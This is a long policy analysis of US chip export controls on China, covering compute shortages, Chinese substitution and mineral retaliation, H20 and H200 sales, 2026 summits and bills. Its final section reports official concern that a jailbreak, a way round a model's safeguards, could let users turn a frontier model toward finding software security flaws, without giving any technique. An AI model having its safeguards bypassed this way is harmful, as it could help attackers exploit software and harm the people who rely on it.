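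The evidence so far suggests that the controls have delayed China modestly. The shortages are real and getting around the controls costs money, but smuggling and rental have offset much of the effect on how much compute China has. The critics are right that the gap in models is small, but it would probably have been small even under much stricter controls, because the leaders are moving so fast.

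Comparing prices, as the economic warfare view recommends, would settle more of this than counting chips again. Researchers could compare the cost of an hour on an H100, or on a Chinese chip that does the same work, in Shanghai and in Texas. If the price gap closed because smugglers had become more efficient rather than because Chinese factories had caught up, stricter enforcement could still reopen it.

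Private tests would also help, particularly if researchers used them to track models from Chinese developers and other latecomers over several years. The French company Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its models trail the leading Chinese ones, so access to chips is not enough. If Chinese developers gained on the American leaders despite having a falling share of the world's compute, compute would be less decisive than the designers of the controls assume. Researchers would also need to know how long Chinese customers wait for service and how much compute their suppliers have left for research, since a shortage may affect both before it affects the best model.

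The remote-access rule will be close to an experiment. If BIS refuses most of the licences that data centres with large Chinese customers will need from February 2027, Chinese developers could lose up to a third of their compute within months. By the formula above, that should add about two months to their lag, starting with the models they release in late 2027. A delay that small will be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases, so the first clear signs are more likely to be higher prices and stricter usage limits.

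## Do the controls make China build more and strike back?

When a shortage raises the price of Nvidia's chips in Shanghai, Huawei's chips become easier to sell there. The controls may therefore slow Chinese AI developers while helping Chinese chipmakers. In an arms race, China would build more because the United States is building more. In an economic war, it would instead concentrate on replacing whatever Washington has cut off, and look for something to withhold in return. In the simplest contest model, both sides would build less.

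### China's plans before October 2022

In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips with 138.7 billion yuan, about $22 billion. A year later it published Made in China 2025, a plan for leadership in ten advanced industries. According to American Affairs' *Reviving Economic Statecraft for National Security*, the plan aimed to replace foreign suppliers, raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 70 per cent by 2025, and eventually capture the most advanced parts of global production. Foreign governments objected so strongly that Beijing stopped using the name, but it kept most of the policies.

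China was far from that target when the US issued the October 2022 rules. In 2021 factories in China made about a sixth of the chips the country used, and foreign-owned plants accounted for more than half of that. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tough policies towards China, concludes that the controls made the drive for self-sufficiency much harder to complete but did not start it.

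The size of the state funds gives some idea of whether the drive then sped up. The second fund, in 2019, had 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, which CSIS's *Collateral Damage* puts at $47.5 billion. Another 47 per cent rise would have made it about 300 billion yuan, so the third fund was roughly 15 per cent larger than this crude trend implies. Two increases are hardly enough to establish a trend, and city governments and state banks also pay for chip factories. Still, the third fund does not look like a sudden change of direction.

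Figures from the trade association SEMI and from company accounts allow a similar comparison.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | Growth a year, 2019–22 | Growth a year, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment bought in China | $13.5 billion | $28.3 billion | $49.6 billion | 28% | 32% |
| Revenue of Naura, a Chinese equipment maker | 4.1 billion yuan | 14.7 billion yuan | 29.8 billion yuan | 54% | 43% |
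| Revenue of the chipmaker SMIC | $3.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.0 billion | 33% | 5% |

Purchases of equipment grew slightly faster after 2022, and the two companies grew more slowly, but these numbers show no obvious break when the controls began. However, 2023 was a bad year for chipmakers everywhere, so Chinese firms might have done worse without a protected market at home. The United States had also put pressure on Chinese firms before 2022, cutting off Huawei in 2019 and restricting sales to SMIC in December 2020. Chinese factories were probably already buying machines then in case the rules became stricter.

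The best-known Chinese success also began before the October 2022 rules. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, and many commentators took it as China's answer to those rules. But the research firm TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since July 2021. SMIC had developed the process without EUV lithography, using older machines that it could still buy.

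CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have made China's effort to produce its own chips more unified, urgent and ambitious. This is plausible, but success in chips would not prove it, because China also came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without a comparable embargo. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses these cases to warn against judging controls by anecdote, without carefully considering what would have happened otherwise.

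### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC's revenue reached about $9.3 billion in 2025, roughly a thirteenth of TSMC's, and most of it came from older kinds of chip. The company does not publish its yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield for Huawei's AI processors was close to 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent.

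Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so doubling the yield halves the manufacturing cost of each good chip. That is a much faster fall than the 10 or 20 per cent a year in the earlier examples of a rival that learns, but it cannot continue for long. Raising the yield from 40 to 60 per cent would cut the cost by another third, and even a perfect yield would cut it by only three-fifths from its level at 40 per cent.

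An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. According to Bloomberg, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Huawei had large stocks of processors that TSMC had unknowingly made for it, and of high-bandwidth memory bought from South Korea before the United States restricted it, so neither number cleanly measures what China can make by itself. Even with this help, Somala and Bye's 2026 estimate puts Huawei's output of computing power at only about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

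Memory may soon limit Huawei more than processors do. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of ordinary working memory, had about 4 per cent of world sales in that market in the second quarter of 2025, according to its share prospectus. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because the manufacturer has to stack chips and connect them through tiny vertical holes. CXMT was still preparing to mass-produce a type that SK Hynix had begun selling in 2022.

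Naura makes machines for etching, depositing and cleaning. In 2024 it earned about 15 per cent as much as Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker. Depending on the estimate, Chinese chipmakers bought about 14 to 35 per cent of their equipment at home in 2024 and 2025. The share for lithography equipment is close to zero. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were requiring at least half of the equipment in chipmakers' new production lines to be domestic, with exceptions where no Chinese machine was suitable.

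### Designing out American parts

A company "designs out" a supplier when it changes a product or factory so that it no longer needs that supplier's goods. A CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) distinguishes this from "design-around", developing a technology that makes a whole category of controlled goods unnecessary. Replacing an American etching machine with one from Naura or a Japanese company is design-out. Chinese firms that base their processors on RISC-V, a free and open set of basic instructions, are designing around the licensed instruction sets of Western companies.

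Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the company's processors with optical cables. According to SemiAnalysis, it delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 system, which has 72 processors. But it uses nearly four times as much electricity, so it gets less than half as much computing from each watt. FDD also points out that Chinese firms need more chips, more power and larger buildings to reach the same performance.

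Designing out American suppliers is hard to reverse. A chip factory trying a new etching machine has to run test wafers through it for months, adjust the steps before and after, and accept more faulty chips in the meantime. Few managers would do this for a slightly worse Chinese machine while American ones are available. If the American supplier can no longer deliver, the factory has to try the Chinese machine, and the Chinese supplier learns from every fault the factory reports. By the time Washington relaxes the rule, the Chinese machine may be good enough, and the factory would have to repeat the whole process to switch back.

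The CSIS report finds that Chinese firms also design their products without American parts that they can still buy, because they expect Washington to restrict those parts later. An American company that makes only ordinary chips can therefore lose customers because of rules that do not cover its products.

### Trying to isolate the effect

The Chinese government's plans and the American controls both gave Chinese firms a reason to switch to domestic suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, partly separates the two by studying what happened when BIS put individual Chinese firms on the Entity List and two similar lists. Made in China 2025 applied to the whole country, so if listed firms changed suppliers more than other Chinese firms did, the plan cannot easily explain the difference.

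The listed firms lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in other countries also earned more, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, whose sales to Chinese customers grew while American companies had to limit theirs.

The researchers compared American suppliers of listed firms with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after. The affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese firms than they otherwise would have, and formed about 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Some probably feared that an unlisted customer would pass their goods on to a listed one. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home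 or in friendly countries within three years.

The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent relative to similar firms, and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Their shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent in the twenty days after an announcement, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. The $130 billion, often cited in arguments against the controls, is a fall in what investors thought the companies were worth, not sales lost in any one year. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, also found that mutual fund managers reacted by selling shares in companies that exported to China.

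This is the best evidence that controls themselves cause substitution, but it has limits. BIS did not choose firms at random. It listed Huawei partly because the company was important, and Beijing had every reason to give Huawei extra help once it was in trouble. Unlisted firms may also have switched suppliers in case they were next, which would make the measured effect too small. The paper counts relationships rather than purchases, so a new Chinese supplier of screws counts as much as a new supplier of lithography machines. The October 2022 rules covered all of China, so they left no unaffected Chinese firms for comparison.

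### The study that found no harm

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reaches a more positive conclusion about American and allied companies. Andreas Schumacher, its author, sorted the 30 companies in the main American index of chip shares by whether the controls had affected them, based on what their managers had told investors. He compared research spending and patent applications in the two years before and after each set of controls.

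| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent applications after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher does not claim that the controls made these companies more innovative. Washington restricted the chips used for AI just as demand for them surged, so the companies affected by the 2022 rules also had the fastest-growing market. They might have spent even more on research if they could have sold freely to China. Patent applications take 18 months to become public, so he could not yet use patent counts to study the 2022 controls. He also chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had shrunk too much to qualify.

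The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Crosignani and colleagues found lower profits and fewer employees but no significant fall in investment in buildings and equipment, and Schumacher found no fall in research. A company that loses some Chinese customers may well dismiss salespeople and keep its engineers. But most of Crosignani and colleagues' cases involve firms that lost a few customers, so neither study provides much evidence about a company that loses all its Chinese customers.

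Other results are less clear. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared, product by product, how American exports to China and to other countries changed between 2017 and 2021, and found no evidence of the effect they had expected from the export controls. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* reports a study that found controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Both studies cover years before the United States restricted advanced chips for the whole country. A firm can often invent a replacement for one foreign component, but it may not be able to replace the machines, the software and the memory if it loses them all at once.

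### What the sellers lost

In the year to January 2023, Nvidia sold $5.8 billion of products to China, 21 per cent of its revenue. Two years later it sold $17 billion there, but this was only 13 per cent of the total because sales elsewhere had grown faster. At 21 per cent of the same total, sales to China would have been about $11 billion higher. Nvidia made up most of this difference by selling the chips to other customers, since it could not make enough for everyone.

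The April 2025 rule requiring a licence for the H20 cost more. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion because it had already made chips that it could not easily sell to anyone else, and it said it would lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. By October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95 per cent to zero. Huang was campaigning against the controls, and his figure left out smuggled and rented chips, but legal sales had clearly collapsed.

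These losses could matter more later. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that as China invests in more advanced chips, American firms lose market share and with it the money they need to develop the next generation. Demand for AI chips has been so strong that Nvidia has not been short of money for research. If demand fell, or if Chinese chips became good enough to compete in Brazil or Indonesia, the lost market would hurt much more.

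Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled an extreme case in which American chip companies suddenly stopped all sales to China. The American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, but firms in mainland China only $9 billion. These are estimates for that case, not effects of the present controls. They suggest that Chinese customers would at first turn mostly to America's allies. Chinese suppliers would gain more if the allies joined the embargo, but China would also go without many of the goods it could no longer import.

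### From gallium to rare earths

China's first responses to the October 2022 rules were mild. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December, and in May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. It began to use its own chokepoints that summer, after Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls on chipmaking machines.

| American or allied action | Chinese response |
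|---|---|
| Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking machines, first half of 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, announced July 2023 |
| BIS tightens its chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, announced three days later |
| BIS adds memory and more machines, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, the next day |
| President Trump announces worldwide tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them, two days later |
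| BIS extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare earth controls, ten days later |

Manufacturers use gallium in radar and fast chargers, germanium in night-vision lenses and antimony in ammunition. China produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), but the world needs only a few hundred tonnes a year. In July 2025 Reuters found that large amounts of antimony were still reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite China's December 2024 ban, much as Nvidia's chips reach China through Malaysia.

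Rare earths gave China far more leverage. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures, and nearly every electric motor in a car or missile contains such magnets. When Chinese officials were slow to approve licences in the spring of 2025, Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

The October 2025 rules would have gone further by applying outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value, and Chinese officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. The rules were in effect China's version of the US foreign direct product rule. China and the United States suspended their latest measures after their presidents met in South Korea at the end of that month.

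The table shows that China usually responded within days, and that its measures became harsher as the American ones did. This pattern is hard to explain as a reaction to American data centres. But the most effective Chinese measure, the licences of April 2025, was a response to tariffs rather than chip controls, so the chip controls deserve only part of the blame for the rare earth crisis. Some of the plans must have been ready in advance, because officials cannot draft such rules that quickly.

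### Whose chokepoint lasts longer

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, asks whose leverage would last longer if both countries used theirs fully. He compares the two chokepoints on five points and finds that the United States has the advantage on all of them.

| | China's rare earths | America's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Most effective at first, because high prices attract new mines and refineries | Keeps China from learning how to make the best chips |
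| Replaceability | Ores are common and the refining methods well known | China has no equal substitute for the best processors |
| Precision | A ban also raises prices for Chinese magnet makers | Officials can set exact performance limits |
| Feedback | Each use persuades other countries to build their own supply | Chinese purchases help pay for the next American generation |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs make refining harder to maintain | Rich companies and investors keep the lead going |

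Past cases support Camba's view of rare earths. After China held back supplies during a dispute with Japan in 2010, prices rose perhaps tenfold, and Japan paid for new sources abroad. New plants are now under way in Canada, Australia and Norway, and could greatly weaken China's position by the early 2030s. Camba admits that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longest to source elsewhere, because they are hard to separate and the market is small.

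The chip chokepoint also has the advantage, which he mentions only in passing, that chips keep improving. A Chinese chip designer has to match a product that Nvidia replaces every year or two, while a new dysprosium refinery only has to match an old one, because a kilogram of dysprosium will be the same in 2035 as it is today.

But Camba applies his argument unevenly. He expects a Chinese ban to create new suppliers of magnets but hardly considers that an American ban will create new suppliers of chips and etching machines. If Chinese customers have to buy from Naura, it gains the experience and income that Camba expects Western refiners to gain. He also credits the American chokepoint both with keeping chips from China and with earning money from selling them there, though Nvidia earns nothing from China on a chip that Washington withholds. To show that smuggling matters little, he cites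 a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put smuggled chips at 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing in 2024. Epoch AI's later figure is about a third.

The events of 2025 are a more serious objection, because a chokepoint can work even if it is short-lived, as long as the other side gives way before it ends. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war. Camba himself accepts that they won a pause in the rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries.

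An example with invented numbers shows why both sides can be right about their own strength. Suppose losing rare earths costs the United States 10 a year for three years, until new refineries open, and losing chips costs China 4 a year indefinitely. After three years the United States has lost 30 and China 12, and China's total loss does not reach 30 until seven and a half years have passed. A government that could wait that long would win on Camba's terms, but one that faces an election in two years and has car factories closing would probably settle.

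China did not win much, however. Its mineral leverage stopped Washington from extending one rule, but the main controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 stayed in force through the rare earth crisis.

### The response to the remote-access rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 was a good test of whether China would also respond to the next American step. On 17 November, a day after BIS filed the rule, the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule is not coercion in the strict sense, because it makes no demand of Beijing. The commerce ministry made a conditional threat, saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access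 to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

By 25 November China had not retaliated. Its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, suspended under the truce, was due to return on 27 November. Beijing could have punished the United States by letting the ban return, without announcing anything new, but on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension. China had already extended the pause on its October 2025 rare earth rules by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Washington did the same for its rule on subsidiaries, which is now on hold until 10 January 2027 (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026).

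China was still retaliating against other American measures in August 2026, when it tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States and barred Chinese firms from dealing with six American organisations. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China imposed the drone controls in response to the American telecoms regulator's restrictions on goods such as routers and drones, and listed the six organisations for supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang. The commerce ministry called its response "overall restrained". Beijing did not present either step as a response to the chip controls.

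Several things may explain why Beijing held back in November. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and left their dispute over chips unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But they plan to meet again in December. Xi also faces a party congress in 2027 and has reason to avoid a crisis before then. A researcher at the commerce ministry told The Straits Times that China was being patient while the Americans decided what to do. A scholar in Shanghai said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next chip rule goes further.

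The rule has also done China little harm so far. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get licences, and BIS may grant many of them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented computing abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. If BIS cut off most of that, Beijing would have much more reason to retaliate, and its mineral controls would be ready to use.

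### A closer fit with economic warfare

China's behaviour since 2022 fits the economic warfare view better than the arms race view. Its chipmakers have put great effort into the goods that the United States restricts, namely chipmaking machines, memory and AI processors, and its government has answered American controls with its own. China has not tried to match what American companies spend on data centres.

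The fit is imperfect because China was working on many of the same goods before anyone withheld them. Its government already wanted to replace foreign suppliers in 2015, so it would probably have paid for chip factories in 2024 even without the controls. Fear of American military power may have been one of its reasons, which leaves some room for the arms race view. The controls seem to have had more effect on which customers would accept Chinese goods than on what the government would fund. In the study by Crosignani and colleagues, listed firms switched suppliers, although the same national plan applied to other firms too.

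The simplest contest model fits the evidence less well than either theory, since both countries are building more than in 2022. But AI progress since then has probably made winning more valuable to both, so we cannot tell from spending figures how much effort the controls discouraged.

In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. Camba writes that when Washington then agreed to allow sales of the much better H200, Beijing signalled that it would limit purchases of those too. A country in a close arms race would normally buy the best equipment its rival was willing to sell. China seems to have worried more that large imports of Nvidia chips would take customers away from Huawei and leave the country vulnerable the next time Washington changed the rules.

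## Selling and bargaining: what American policy since 2025 shows about its aims

Washington refused to allow sales of H200 chips to China until December 2025, and when it did allow them, Beijing kept the chips out. What a government agrees to sell is some evidence of what it wants. A government waging economic war should sell only goods that its rival could replace cheaply. One using coercive sanctions should sell in return for a change in the rival's behaviour, and one pursuing containment should sell hardly anything while the rival is still growing stronger. American officials have done some of all three since 2025.

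### Chips for magnets

The second Trump administration began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. In late May, while Chinese officials held up exports of rare earth magnets, it stopped American companies from selling chip design software to Chinese customers. It lifted the software ban in early July, after the two governments reached a deal on magnets, and two weeks later it told Nvidia it would license the H20.

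The software ban is as clear an example of coercive sanctions as any of the chip controls, since Washington imposed it over a specific grievance and lifted it within six weeks. The case of the H20 chip is less clear. Officials had restricted it as a danger to national security, but in July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was part of the deal over magnets, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it a "negotiating chip". China had also restricted the magnets in April, so the exchange only restored each country's access to something it had been able to buy in March.

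In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. The payment would not reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands. Trump defended the deal by saying the H20 was obsolete. His argument had some merit by Førland's test of what a rival could replace, because Huawei already made processors with more raw computing power. However, the H20's fast memory made it very good at running finished models.

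Few sales followed. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders found this insulting, and regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### From the truce to the H200

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended its newest rare earth rules and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. The United States halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended the rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump said the two had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not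 Nvidia's Blackwell series. The Wall Street Journal reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and other advisers had talked Trump out of offering a cut-down Blackwell.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has between six and seven times the processing power and Huawei made nothing as good. Trump announced it after the truce and didn't name anything that China would do in return, so it doesn't look like coercion either.

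The January 2026 rule that put the decision into effect requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips. It also limits China to half as much of a product's computing power as American customers have bought, and the exporter has to show that the sale will not make American buyers wait longer. These conditions address the concern that sales to China would leave fewer chips for American buyers, but not the concern about what Chinese developers will do with the chips they receive.

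The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials collect their 25 per cent as an import tariff. The chips travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and then go on to China.

### How many H200s China bought

Even with American permission, shipments of H200 chips to China were slow. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported in late August that the first had shipped and that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country. H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July.

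Sales then picked up and stopped again. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

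Nobody has published an exact total. If an H200 costs about $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000, or fewer if that sum also covered other equipment. Grunewald's estimate that about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November is compatible with this, since some chips may have been sold but not yet delivered. Even 80,000 would increase China's compute by only about 3 per cent, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of that compute.

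The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth. They would bring Chinese developers about a month closer to American ones, by the formula that converts a ratio of compute into a delay. Huawei planned to make the same number of its leading chip in all of 2026, which helps explain why Beijing hesitated to let the Hong Kong chips in.

Bessent gave a similar explanation in November, speaking of a "paucity of orders" from a country building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the stock in Hong Kong suggests that Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let them have.

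### The meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the first two meetings they set up a Board of Trade, agreed on a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Ng recounts. In September they also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

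BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It could have waited a week, which suggests that the government did not value the truce above everything else. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales and preparing for a Chinese response.

The timing may have had more to do with Nvidia than with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over allegations about his private life. They included a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips, and some reports linked her to Chinese intelligence. Huang, who was back in his job by the end of the month, says he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information. The scandal made loose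 controls much harder to defend in Washington.

The Shenzhen meeting settled little about chips. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". The presidents left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to a fourth meeting, in Miami in mid-December. Their main agreement on AI, according to Bessent, was that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement extends that principle to other military operations.

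### The case for selling

Huang has often argued for selling chips to China. In written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the country "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. He therefore accepts the aim of an American lead, but thinks the United States can keep that lead while selling to China.

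Two days earlier he had told House investigators that shutting out American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and spread its own standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei had become one of the world's largest suppliers of 5G mobile networks, while the United States had no comparable company.

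Lutnick's tactless word "addicted" describes a real mechanism. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its software, CUDA, and would have to adapt and retest those programs to use Huawei's chips. Like chip factories that can still buy American machines, developers who can still buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to switch, and Huawei learns less without them as customers.

The contest model shows when this could work. In the earlier example, B's cost of compute starts at twice A's and falls by 10 per cent a year as B learns. If A instead sells B chips at 1.5 times A's cost, and B therefore stops improving its own, A's chance of winning is 60 per cent every year. Under an embargo, A's chance starts at 67 per cent but drops below 60 after about 2.7 years, and from then on A would have been better off selling.

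If B buys the chips and keeps improving its own, A gets worse odds in the early years and nothing in return later. Chinese policy is closer to this second case. By rationing H200s, Beijing lets its AI companies have some good chips while leaving most of the market to Huawei, so Huawei has a protected market whether or not Washington allows sales. Beijing probably rations American chips partly because Washington has shown that it may cut them off, as Huang could argue, but China was trying to replace foreign chips years before it had any trouble buying Nvidia's.

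Huang also makes a financial argument. In May 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said it was effectively closed to American industry. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has not lacked money for research, though sales on that scale would pay for a great deal of it. The government's share, a quarter of $2.4 billion, is $600 million, or less than 0.01 per cent of annual federal spending. Revenue is therefore a poor explanation of the policy unless officials expected far larger sales.

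### The reply from Congress and Anthropic

"We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a July 2026 policy statement quoted by EconoTimes. In January he had compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His view makes most sense if the decisive period in AI comes before Huawei can catch up. Each man's position also suits his company.

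Members of both parties in Congress oppose the sales. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, described a global race that would have a winner and said the "door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wants to rein in AI development in general. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records her saying that she had not met anyone in either party who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States. Senators can therefore support denying China chips whether they want America to win the race or AI to slow down everywhere.

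Huang told the committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had followed the rules. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Several bills would take some of these decisions away from the president.

| Bill | What it would do | How far it got |
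|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones | In the Senate's defence bill, October 2025; negotiators dropped it in December |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the use of chips through the cloud | Passed the House in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2 |
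| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of checking their location | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025 |

Bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. The BIS rule of November 2026 already does much of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do, but this president or a later one could withdraw it.

### A control on models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions from chips to an AI model. It ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed for selected users. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched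 both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might let people use Fable 5 to find security flaws in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

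The controls lasted 18 days. In late June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

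The order made little sense as a way of holding back China. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, though some Chinese developers got in through fraudulent accounts. The order mostly affected customers in allied countries. The European Union had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, according to The Next Web (2026), and some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch".

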